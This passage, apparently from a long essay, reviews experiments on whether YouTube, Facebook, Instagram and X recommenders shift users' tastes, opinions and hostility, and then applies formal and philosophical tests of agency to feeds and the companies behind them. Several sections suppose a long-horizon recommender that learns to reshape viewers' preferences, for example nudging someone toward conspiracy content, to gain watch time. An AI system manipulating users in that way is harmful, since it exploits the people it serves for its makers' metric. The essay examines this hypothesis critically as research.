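Among people who saw the prediction beforehand, those shown the high number gave ratings 0.7 points higher than those shown the low one. With about 30 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that would fit the data) runs from 0.2 to 1.2. When the researchers described the recommender as an early version still being tested, the gap shrank to 0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

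The second experiment, with 197 people, used a working recommender built for the study and shifted its predictions up or down by 1.5 points. Ratings differed by about half a point between people shown raised predictions and those shown lowered ones, while accurate predictions had no more effect than showing no prediction. In the third experiment, which used jokes, the effect grew in proportion to the size of the shift.

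This is early evidence that a recommender can affect what people say they like, but weaker evidence that it affects what they actually like. A prediction shown after the episode affected ratings as much as one shown before, and the later prediction can't have changed how much people enjoyed the episode while watching it. It probably influenced how they turned a vague impression into a score. The experiments measured ratings given within minutes, so they can't show whether anyone went on to choose more comedies. They also tested the effect of displaying a predicted rating, which most social media feeds don't do.

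### YouTube and the radicalization claim

In the late 2010s, the best-known accusation against a recommender was that YouTube's radicalized viewers. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the site "the Great Radicalizer" in The New York Times in 2018, and journalists described viewers who had started with ordinary videos and followed recommendations to extreme ones. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said the change cut the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70 percent. Nobody outside the company can rebuild the earlier system, so later measurements can't show whether the accusation was true when people first made it.

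*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of study that gave different results. Audits, in which bots or people followed recommendations by a fixed rule, found that the recommendations had a political slant. Studies of real people's browsing found that, on average, their viewing of radical videos didn't increase over time or as sessions got longer. People who watched radical videos also tended to visit other sites with similar content.

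Neither bots nor browsing records show how YouTube's recommendations compare with what people would have watched on their own. Suppose a bot clicks on every top recommendation and 20 percent of what it watches is highly partisan. If the person it represents would have reached 30 percent on her own, following the recommendations would have reduced her exposure, but the bot's viewing history doesn't show what she would have chosen. Browsing records show what people watched but not what YouTube offered them.

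Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two. They began with the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022, and selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 were almost entirely centrist and 93 contained a good deal of far-right material. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then carried on with the videos that the person had really watched next. The other three followed simple rules for another 60 videos:

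- Up next: watch the first video in the sidebar.
- Random sidebar: watch one of the top 30 sidebar videos, chosen at random.
- Random homepage: watch one of the top 15 homepage videos, chosen at random.

The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, with zero as neutral and a standard deviation of 0.08 across videos. "Far right" here means more than two standard deviations to the right, which is a statistical label and not a judgement of the video's content.

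For centrist viewers, the four bots watched videos with much the same politics. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed the algorithm watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched, and the gap was widest for the most partisan people. In the study's regression, the starting gap was 0.029 for up next (95 percent interval 0.027 to 0.032), 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage, before adjusting for how much centrist or far-right material the person had watched. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024) reports that the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that February and describes it as part of a growing body of research against the conventional view of algorithms and extremism.

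The researchers also tested how long old viewing habits affect YouTube's recommendations. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, their sidebars looked like those of a centrist. Their homepages became neutral on average in about the same time, but still showed a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history made the homepage slower to change but had no effect on the sidebar. A user who complains that YouTube keeps recommending videos about an old interest could therefore be right about her homepage even if her sidebar has already adjusted.

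Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that they compressed months of viewing into two or three days, covered only desktop computers, and gave every video on a channel the same score. A more basic problem is that they define "preference" as the partisanship of what the person watched minus that of what the rule-following bot watched. If YouTube's recommendations had given a man his taste for far-right videos in 2017, they would count that taste as his own.

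Their rules also leave out a plausible kind of viewer, one who picks the most extreme video from every list of recommendations rather than the first or a random one. The study is good evidence that, since 2019, passively following YouTube's suggestions hasn't usually led people to more partisan videos than they choose for themselves. It measures exposure, so it provides little evidence about how anyone's preferences formed.

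Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied who watches extreme YouTube channels, using surveys and browsing records from 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most of the viewing came from a small group who had already expressed high levels of racial and gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other websites, and people who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for them. This counts against the idea that YouTube leads ordinary viewers to extreme channels. But the study can't rule out that some of the small group first found such a channel through a recommendation years before.

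Rare effects are also hard to find in samples of this size. In Paul's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, researchers warn that "even low levels of algorithmic amplification can have damaging consequences" across YouTube's audience, which the article puts at about 247 million Americans. If recommendations radicalized one user in 10,000, that would be nearly 25,000 people, but a random sample of 1,181 would probably include none.

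Results for long videos may not carry over to short ones. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) describes an audit led by Mert Can Cakmak that classified 685,842 videos. Recommendations that started from political clips tended to drift towards ordinary entertainment. This agrees with the other recent YouTube findings, though it again concerns what the system offers rather than its effects on viewers.

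### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change opinions in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and offered real videos. They also captured more than 125,000 of YouTube's own recommendations and altered them so that some people got a balanced choice and others got one that leaned towards a particular side.

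In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions about their views. The altered recommendations substantially changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy opinions. Liu and colleagues detected no polarizing effect from more partisan recommendations.

People watched the slanted videos recommended to them but kept their opinions, at least for the length of one sitting. Because they followed the recommendations, the experiment could test whether the videos influenced their opinions. Changing what people watch is evidently much easier than changing what they think about it. This is a problem for Russell's argument, which depends on recommendations changing people as well as what they watch.

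Twenty-three minutes, however, may be too short to reveal an influence that builds up over a year. Google's advertising staff needed about three months to measure how advertisements gradually changed people's willingness to click.

### Switching the algorithm off at Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments on real feeds took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to study Facebook and Instagram. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Another experiment from the project reduced how much people saw from like-minded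 sources, which didn't measurably change polarization either.

A dispute followed over whether the ordinary feed in the study was typical. After the election, Meta made temporary emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) showed that these changes reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed during the period that Guess and colleagues were studying. The people who kept the algorithm were therefore using a version that showed less misinformation than usual for part of the study.

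This criticism changes what the two groups represent, but the comparison between them is still sound because assignment was random. The criticism matters most for the finding that people saw more untrustworthy material in the chronological feed, since Meta was suppressing such material in the algorithmic one. The attitude results come from comparing a chronological feed with the emergency version of the algorithm, and the ordinary version might have had effects that this one didn't. Outside researchers can't find out, because only Meta could rerun the old ranking.

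### Switching it on at X

Gauthier and colleagues used a setting that X already offered, so they did not have to depend on the platform. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay for seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 people finished. Before the experiment, 76 percent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so the researchers could separately estimate the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

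The table gives effects in standard deviations, with 95 percent intervals. Most of the intervals for results that weren't statistically significant are approximations based on the reported P values. A positive number for opinions means a move in the conservative direction.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
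| Policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.08) |
| All opinions on policy and current events | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.06) |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.03) | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.03) |

Switching the algorithm on made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2), and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0). The change appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

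The effects of switching the algorithm on and off seem to differ in size, though a difference in statistical significance alone wouldn't show this. If switching off had simply undone the effect of switching on, opinions should have moved by about −0.12, well outside the interval of −0.03 to 0.06 for switching off. The two estimates of the algorithm's influence are about 0.14 apart, with an interval of very roughly 0.05 to 0.24.

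Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the carry-over that Milli's team described, in which people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those given the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 percent of those who weren't. If the users given the algorithm had gone back to their chronological feeds, they would have seen 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts there.

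Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed already differed from the others. The study didn't assign people their original setting, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more often college graduates. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but people who seek out a setting may also care more about controlling what they see and react more strongly when they lose that control. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

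If the account they favour is correct, it also helps explain the Meta result. Facebook and Instagram users had lived with an algorithm for years before anyone switched it off. It could have had a large effect on them long before the three months in which nothing changed, though the result doesn't show that it did.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Turning a whole algorithm on or off changes thousands of things at once, whereas Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one thing in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Affective polarization is hostility towards people who support the other party. The work was published in *Science* in 2025.

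In the summer before the 2024 election, the researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and had them install a browser extension. Whenever a participant opened the For You feed, the extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up 10.6 percent of what people saw before the experiment changed anything.

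After three days without changes, the participants entered a week of treatment. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of the 727 participants. In the other, with 529 participants, it inserted extra hostile posts from the participant's own political side. Each experiment had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 in short surveys in the feed during the study and in a questionnaire after the week ended.

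| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Warmth, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

Both groups moved in the expected direction, and the effects didn't differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

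Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of rising hostility in American society, which makes two degrees sound dramatic. The intervals around the estimates nearly reach zero, so the true effect after the experiment could be almost nothing or twice the estimate, and nobody knows whether it would have lasted a month. The effects on anger and sadness were gone by the final questionnaire.

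An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain adds that the experiment took place in the most heated phase of the campaign, among people whose feeds already contained a lot of politics. The expert thinks the experiment helps reconcile the earlier findings, because changing how much hostility people see has a measurable effect, even though changing which side they hear from often does little. That would also fit the X experiment, in which the algorithm altered the mix of posts in many ways but did not change feelings towards the other party.

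The result shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. Because the comparison group kept X's algorithm, the study couldn't show whether that algorithm had made people more hostile than a chronological feed would have.

### Reading a null result

"No effect" can mean that researchers ruled out a large effect, or that their estimate was too imprecise to tell. The confidence interval shows which. For X users whose algorithmic feed was turned off, it excluded a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in overall opinions. By contrast, a study with 100 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

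Even a large experiment can miss an effect if the exposure is too brief. Suppose one evening of slanted videos moves opinions by 0.01 standard deviations. An experiment with two groups of 4,500 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more, so this effect would be too small to see. A hundred such evenings would produce a very large shift of one standard deviation if the effect accumulated without fading, but no lasting change if it wore off by each morning. A one-evening experiment can't distinguish these cases, so critics of the null results are no more justified in assuming that effects accumulate than defenders are in assuming that they fade.

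Switching off an algorithm leaves a user's followed accounts in place, whereas leaving the platform removes both. Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook. Deactivation reduced political polarization in 2018. In 2020 it reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These studies suggest that social media has political effects that an on-off test of the algorithm can miss. But they can't show how much is due to ranking, because people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts, their groups and a way to pass the time.

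Experiments that randomly assign individuals to feeds can also miss effects that reach both groups. If a ranking formula rewards furious posts, politicians may learn to write them. People with a chronological feed will see these posts too, as will people who get their politics from television. Both groups in an experiment would have become angrier, so comparing them would show no difference. If a calmer ranking had improved politics for everyone, the experiment would miss that benefit too. To detect either effect, researchers would have to compare whole communities with and without the algorithm, but platforms seldom introduce a feed in a way that allows this.

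Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. If one user in a thousand moved by two standard deviations, the average would move by 0.002 standard deviations, far too little for any of these experiments to detect.

These points explain how a real effect could go undetected, but they are not evidence that one exists. Someone who dismisses every null result because the study was too short, too late or too small makes their belief in the algorithm's power impossible to test.

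### Whether the harms are overstated

Budak and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case that claims in public debate go beyond the evidence. Reviewing research on online misinformation, they reject three common beliefs: that most people see a lot of harmful content, that algorithms are largely responsible for this exposure, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization. The evidence suggests that average exposure is low and concentrated among a small fringe of people who are strongly motivated to seek out such content.

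Research on YouTube found that extreme channels had a small audience who mostly sought them out, and that the recommender made the most partisan users' viewing more moderate. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite work showing that the closure of Parler, a right-wing social network, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content people consumed overall, because they found it elsewhere. If demand is that persistent, changing one platform's ranking may accomplish less than its critics hope.

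The case is weaker as a claim about ranking in general, because most of the reassuring results describe YouTube after 2019, or Facebook and Instagram users who had already had algorithmic feeds for years. The experiments on X found measurable effects on ordinary participants, including people who hadn't sought out activist accounts until the algorithm showed them some. Reducing hostile posts on X also made participants feel warmer towards the other party, even though such posts were only about a tenth of what they saw.

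Critics of the reassuring view also point out that a tiny average effect on hundreds of millions of people could decide a close election. But this is true of any influence on voters, including local newspapers and the weather on polling day, and it doesn't establish whether recommenders have such an effect.

The two sides agree on more than their public claims suggest. Budak and colleagues want platforms held to account for harms at the extremes, where consumption is highest and the risk of violence greatest. They also note that research is scarce outside the United States and Western Europe, where the harms may be more serious. On present evidence, YouTube's algorithm probably hasn't turned typical viewers into extremists in the years since 2019. Feeds can still influence political opinion, as one on X did in 2023.

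### Changed preferences, changed opinions and changed exposure

Most of the research measures changes in people's opinions or in what they see. A person's opinions can change without a change in what she wants. For example, someone who now thinks that inflation is the country's most urgent problem may want the same things from her feed, and from life, as she did before.

| Study | Outcome | What it bears on |
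|---|---|---|
| Cosley and colleagues; Adomavicius and colleagues | Ratings of a film, programme or joke | Stated preferences, within minutes |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Videos watched by bots | Exposure |
| Liu and colleagues | Videos chosen, then views on policy | Exposure and opinion |
| Guess and colleagues | Posts seen, time spent, political attitudes | Exposure and opinion |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party, anger | Attitudes and mood |
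| Gauthier and colleagues | Views on policy and news; accounts followed | Opinion, and possibly preferences |

The evidence that comes closest to showing a lasting change in what people want is that users followed new accounts on X. They chose to follow these accounts and chose to keep them in their feeds. Yet someone may have wanted such an account all along without knowing it existed, like the chess fan who learns from a clip that a tournament is on. To distinguish a change in what people want from a change in what they know, researchers could show them short descriptions of unfamiliar accounts of both kinds before and after seven weeks on the algorithm. If only their knowledge had changed, they would be no more drawn to unfamiliar conservative accounts at the end than at the beginning.

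There is experimental evidence that a deployed feed can change opinions and feelings, and that displayed predictions can alter stated tastes. None of these experiments demonstrates the preference shift that Russell's argument requires.

Even a clear demonstration would not show why the recommender behaved as it did. When X's algorithm was turned on, engagement rose and opinions became more conservative. Two explanations fit these results. The system may have learned to make people conservative because conservatives click more, or, in the simpler explanation from the forum thread, it may show whatever gets clicks now and gain nothing by changing anyone. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one, so the software was picking popular posts. Some of these posts came from conservative activists and persuaded some readers. People at X may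 also have influenced the selection, since Gauthier and colleagues say that effects like these depend on the platform owner's preferences.

Piccardi and colleagues' engagement figures are more direct evidence. If making people hostile increased engagement, showing them more hostile posts should increase it too. Neither experiment significantly changed visits, time spent, likes or reposts, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. Political posts of every kind drew more engagement than other posts, so a system that maximized engagement could raise the amount of hostility merely by showing more politics.

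They conclude that any effect on engagement would be small. That is too confident for reposts, where the rate was 1.07 percent among people who saw extra hostile posts and 0.52 percent in their comparison group. The experiment was too small to tell whether this difference was real, but a real difference of that size would interest any platform. The experiment also lasted only a week, and the gain in Russell's argument might appear only after a user had changed. To look for that gain, researchers could give everyone the same feed again after the treatment ended, as Google did with its advertisements, and see whether the people who had become more hostile now clicked more. If they did, the platform would stand to gain from hostility, but researchers would still need the training and testing records to show that its system ranked posts as it did because of that gain.

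## Deciding whether the recommender is an agent

Even if a platform published training and testing records showing that its software ranked hostile posts highly because hostile users click more, two readers who accepted those records could still disagree about whether the software is an agent. Computer scientists have never agreed on what the word means. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes Wooldridge and Jennings making this complaint in 1995. They described a weak notion of agency, which requires a system to work by itself, interact with other agents, respond to its surroundings and take the initiative. Their stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief and intention. Recommenders differ in how well they fit even the weak notion. Software that decides when to send a user a notification takes the initiative, but software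 that waits for the user to open the app hardly does.

Other tests are more exact, and it is easiest to compare them on the same four candidates:

- a chronological feed;
- a ranker, here meaning a model trained on past reactions, combined with a fixed value formula;
- a long-horizon recommender trained by reinforcement learning;
- the company, including the staff who test new versions, keep the winners and retrain the models.

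### Treating a feed as though it had wants

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people can predict some systems by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. He called this the intentional stance, and held that any system they can predict this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Physics describes a falling stone better, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but "it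 wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

A chronological feed is like the stone. The rule "newest first" determines the position of every post, so saying that the feed "wants to keep me informed" adds only the false suggestion that important news will come first.

The ranker is more like AlphaGo. No user could work through gigabytes of parameters, but one who thinks "it wants my attention" will expect posts like those she replied to yesterday, and will often be right. However, Dennett also described a design stance, which Orseau and his co-authors leave aside, in which we predict what a thing will do from what its makers designed it to do. "It sorts posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions" is a design description nearly as short as "it wants my attention", and it is more accurate when the two lead to different predictions. Something that wanted her attention would have no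 reason to interrupt her with advertisements. It would also avoid a post that she would answer furiously before deleting the app, whereas a formula that gives weight to replies would favour that post.

The intentional stance is a useful shortcut for someone who doesn't know the recommender's formula, but an engineer can do without it. It helps more with a long-horizon recommender. If we assume that the recommender wants as much of a viewer's time as possible over the next three days, we can correctly predict that it will suggest a conspiracy series, even though a comedy clip would hold her for more minutes today.

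### Predictions in new conditions

There is a serious objection to defining agency by the intentional stance. If "agent" means only that treating the system as having goals has predicted its behavior so far, the label gives no reason to expect those predictions to hold in circumstances nobody has observed. A description that has worked for a year may fail as soon as the feed involves a new kind of choice. Expecting it to keep working requires other support, such as knowledge of the mechanism or of what this kind of training tends to produce.

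The stance may explain what people mean by "agent", but they still have to study the machinery to learn which goal to attribute. A defender of the stance concedes most of this practical point by replying that a good description in terms of goals should also predict new cases, and that people should build it to match whatever really causes the behaviour.

Suppose a platform adds a message suggesting that users take a break. Showing it to a woman would shorten her viewing tonight by ten minutes but make her less likely to quit the app this month. A myopic ranker would never show it, while a recommender that counted her viewing over the whole month might. If no earlier item had involved this trade-off, the two systems could have produced identical feeds all year, and "it wants my attention" would have fitted both. Anyone who could see the reward used in training could distinguish them immediately.

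### Agent or device

Orseau and his co-authors turned the stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it optimizes, allowing for mistakes. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was more than 900 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, although an onlooker might have said it wanted to avoid walls. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because that balloon was hard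 to reach.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this works for feeds. Software chooses the top post from each of 20 pairs, and an observer compares two descriptions of its choices, one a rule and the other a goal. She doesn't know how often either description fails, so she treats every error rate as equally likely. If a description matches k of the 20 choices, the probability of the whole record under that description is 1/(21 × C(20, k)), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from 20.

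For a chronological feed, "newest first" matches all 20 choices, while "get a reaction" matches 10, because the newer post is the more engaging one half the time. The odds that the feed is a device are therefore C(20, 10), or 184,756, to 1. For a ranker that always picks the more engaging post, "get a reaction" matches all 20 choices and "newest first" matches 10, so an observer who knows no rule except "newest first" will conclude by the same odds that the ranker is an agent. If she also knows the predictor and the value formula, she can test the rule "highest score first", which matches all 20 choices too, and the odds fall to even.

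The ranker is therefore almost certainly an agent to a user and a borderline case to an engineer. Orseau and colleagues accept such results because they define the probability that a system is an agent as subjective and dependent on what the observer knows. A long-horizon recommender is harder to reduce to a rule because it sometimes doesn't choose the post with the highest immediate score. But an engineer who could read its learned estimates of later reward could again describe it with a short rule, "highest estimate first".

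### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could pass for something trying to stop the water. They propose asking what would happen if the system's actions had different effects. An agent would change its policy if it could learn about the difference. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it doesn't count as an agent.

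A thermostat also fails the test for agency, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning, the trained policy generally isn't an agent once it is frozen, but the training process is.

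To apply this test to a feed, suppose that people have always replied to angry posts but start replying to jokes instead. A chronological feed doesn't change. A ranker with frozen parameters keeps applying the same rule, but after engineers retrain it on the new reactions, it moves jokes to the top. The ranker therefore passes the test only if we count its retraining as part of the system, and that system's goal is to get immediate replies.

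Now suppose people reply as before, but angry posts start to make them quit after a month. Retraining the ranker changes little, because its formula doesn't count quitting. The company would respond if it ran its tests long enough for versions full of angry posts to start losing. A long-horizon recommender would also respond if its engineers kept training it and its reward reached that far ahead. The test therefore identifies a different goal for each system, which is more informative than only deciding whether each one is an agent.

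X's predictor is a less clear case because it reads a user's recent reactions. Even with frozen parameters, it could start ranking jokes higher for a user who had begun replying to them. This might be a change of policy, or the same policy applied to new inputs. Kenton's method requires the modeller to decide which variables are "mechanisms", meaning those that set how the others behave. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticize this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* because modellers can draw essentially the same system with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent in only one of the drawings.

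Kenton and his co-authors also examine Everitt's proposal to reward the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. If engineers build that model from past user data, then a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the model's predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton's team says one can interpret this as the recommender influencing people in a goal-directed way.

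That interpretation seems too strong for a myopic ranker. Suppose people begin to tire of angry posts after seeing a few. A retrained ranker will show fewer of them. It has then adapted to an effect of its own recommendations, but it still picks each post only for the next reaction. We would have better evidence that a recommender seeks to influence people if it gave up reactions now to do so.

The result also depends on which variables the diagram includes. If the diagram omits the real goal, the method labels whatever leads directly to it as the goal instead. For example, a diagram of a platform that included clicks but left out revenue would show a company that cares about clicks for their own sake.

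Not everyone thinks a system's origin should affect whether it counts as an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) ignores how a machine came to exist and asks whether its internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about things it can't observe. On this approach, two identical rankers get the same verdict even if one came from years of testing and the other resulted from a typing error. But a machine with no outputs can also be interpreted this way, so the "actions" in the interpretation may have no effect on the world.

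### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott's team replaces the yes or no with a number. Their measure is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, it is:

goal-directedness = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln p(choice) − ln(1/n)]

Here p(choice) is the probability that something pursuing the goal would make the choice the system made. It is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the option's expected value for that goal. When β is zero, the pursuer chooses at random, and when β is very large, it almost always takes the best option. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

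To apply this to feeds, take items A and B again. Users click on A with probability 0.5 and on B with probability 0.4 the first time they see it. For half of them, seeing B raises their probability of clicking on it to 0.7, and for the other half only to 0.5. Each user gets two recommendations, and the second is always whichever item the user is then more likely to click on. Starting with B yields 1.1 expected clicks per user in the first half and 0.9 in the second, while starting with A yields 1.0 for every user.

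A ranker starts with A for everybody. A long-horizon recommender that can tell the two halves apart starts with B only for the users whom B would change more. A chronological feed starts with whichever item is newer, which is A half the time. Their scores for the first choice are:

| | Goal: first click | Goal: total clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 0 | 0 |
| Ranker | 0.69 | 0 |
| Long-horizon recommender | 0 | 0.69 |

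The ranker is as goal-directed as the planner, but towards a different goal. The company chooses whether to keep a new version. If in nine out of ten equally clear tests staff keep the version that brings more people back, the company's goal-directedness score for return visits is 0.37.

The measure would also give 0.69 to a feed that always showed the item a user was least likely to click, because her clicks would predict its choices just as well. A chronological feed gets the maximum score if the "goal" is to show new posts, as does any fixed rule whose goal is defined as producing its own output. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals over outcomes in the world, not the system's own actions. An easier goal also gets a lower score. In one of their simulated grids, widening the target from one square to three cut the best policy's score from 37.8 to 16.8. Similarly,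 if almost any clip will keep a tired user watching, her continued watching is weak evidence that the feed aims to keep her there.

The measure can also handle unknown goals, as when someone suspects that a recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but doesn't know in what way. In this example from MacDermott's team, the method searches for the goal concerning those preferences that best predicts the system's choices. A high score could still be misleading. If a myopic ranker shows extreme posts because they get clicks, and the posts reliably make people extreme, then "make people extreme" will predict its choices very well. The team acknowledges that a goal can fit the conditions tested and fail elsewhere. An extreme post that hardly anyone clicks on would expose the mistake, because the ranker would drop it.

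Outsiders can't calculate the score from recorded feeds, because the method requires running different policies and observing the results. Only the platform could do that on real users.

### Whose goals they are

Some philosophers are more interested in where the goal came from. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa minimally defines an agent as something distinct from its environment that acts there by itself, according to a goal or norm. AI systems can meet these conditions, but Popa argues that they pursue goals people set, and that any goals they find for themselves are sub-goals of those. By contrast, no designer gave animals their goals of survival and reproduction. Popa concludes that AI systems can have agency but not moral agency, so people remain responsible for what the systems do.

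Popa's example is a mental health monitoring app that overestimates the risk of self-harm whenever it is unsure. This makes sense if the purpose is to get people to seek help, but that purpose can't be inferred from how the software works. Similarly, turning a viewer into a conspiracy fan would be a sub-goal for a long-horizon recommender, and watch time would be the goal its makers chose.

This account is good for deciding who should be held responsible for a feed but less good for predicting what the feed will show, because a sub-goal can work against the goal it serves. For example, a company that wants to keep customers for years might reward its recommender for watch time, and end up with one that increases watch time in the short term by wearing customers out.

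In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Patrick Butlin puts more weight on how a system learns and chooses. He argues that reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment may also act for reasons. A long-horizon recommender would meet the first standard. It would meet the second only if it predicted a recommendation's likely consequences before making it. The YouTube system of 2019 did not need to do this, because it had learned directly which videos tended to precede high rewards.

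Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats agency as several qualities that come in degrees: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Each system therefore gets a profile, much as in Crook's work on AI systems. The ranker runs without supervision and affects millions of people, but it doesn't plan. With a profile, people don't have to argue about where to draw the line, but they still have to decide which qualities matter for a given purpose.

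### The four candidates compared

None of these works assesses all four candidates, so most of the verdicts below come from applying a work's test to a candidate it doesn't discuss.

| Test | Chronological feed | Ranker | Long-horizon recommender | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Adds nothing | Helps those who don't know the formula | Helps predict sacrifices of clicks | Helps |
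| Orseau and colleagues | Device | Agent to a user, even odds to an engineer | The same, but harder to reduce to a rule | Probably an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent once frozen | Not an agent once frozen | Agent |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Zero towards clicks | High towards the next click | High towards total clicks | Above zero towards return visits |
| Popa | Automatic only | Agency in pursuit of human goals | Agency in pursuit of human goals | Includes the people who set the goals |
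| Butlin | Not covered | Not covered | Minimal agency | Not covered |
| Dung | Low in most respects | Low on planning | Higher on planning | High in most respects |

The tests mostly agree about the chronological feed and the company, but they disagree about the two candidates in between. Kenton's test and MacDermott's measure differ on a frozen ranker because MacDermott's measure scores its current behavior, while Kenton's test depends on whether the ranker would change. Orseau's result depends on what the observer knows, which doesn't affect the other two formal methods. Popa can call the ranker an agent without contradicting someone who believes that only people have goals of their own.

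### The case against calling it an agent

Someone who has read X's code could reasonably think that asking whether the recommender is an agent makes a simple thing mysterious. The software sorts posts by a formula that doesn't account for what the user will do tomorrow. In 2010, Facebook ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which combined the user's closeness to the poster, the type of item and its age. Engineers set the weights by hand, and people could explain what the formula did without attributing desires to it. Replacing the engineers' guesses with learned probabilities made the predictions more precise but didn't make the system plan ahead.

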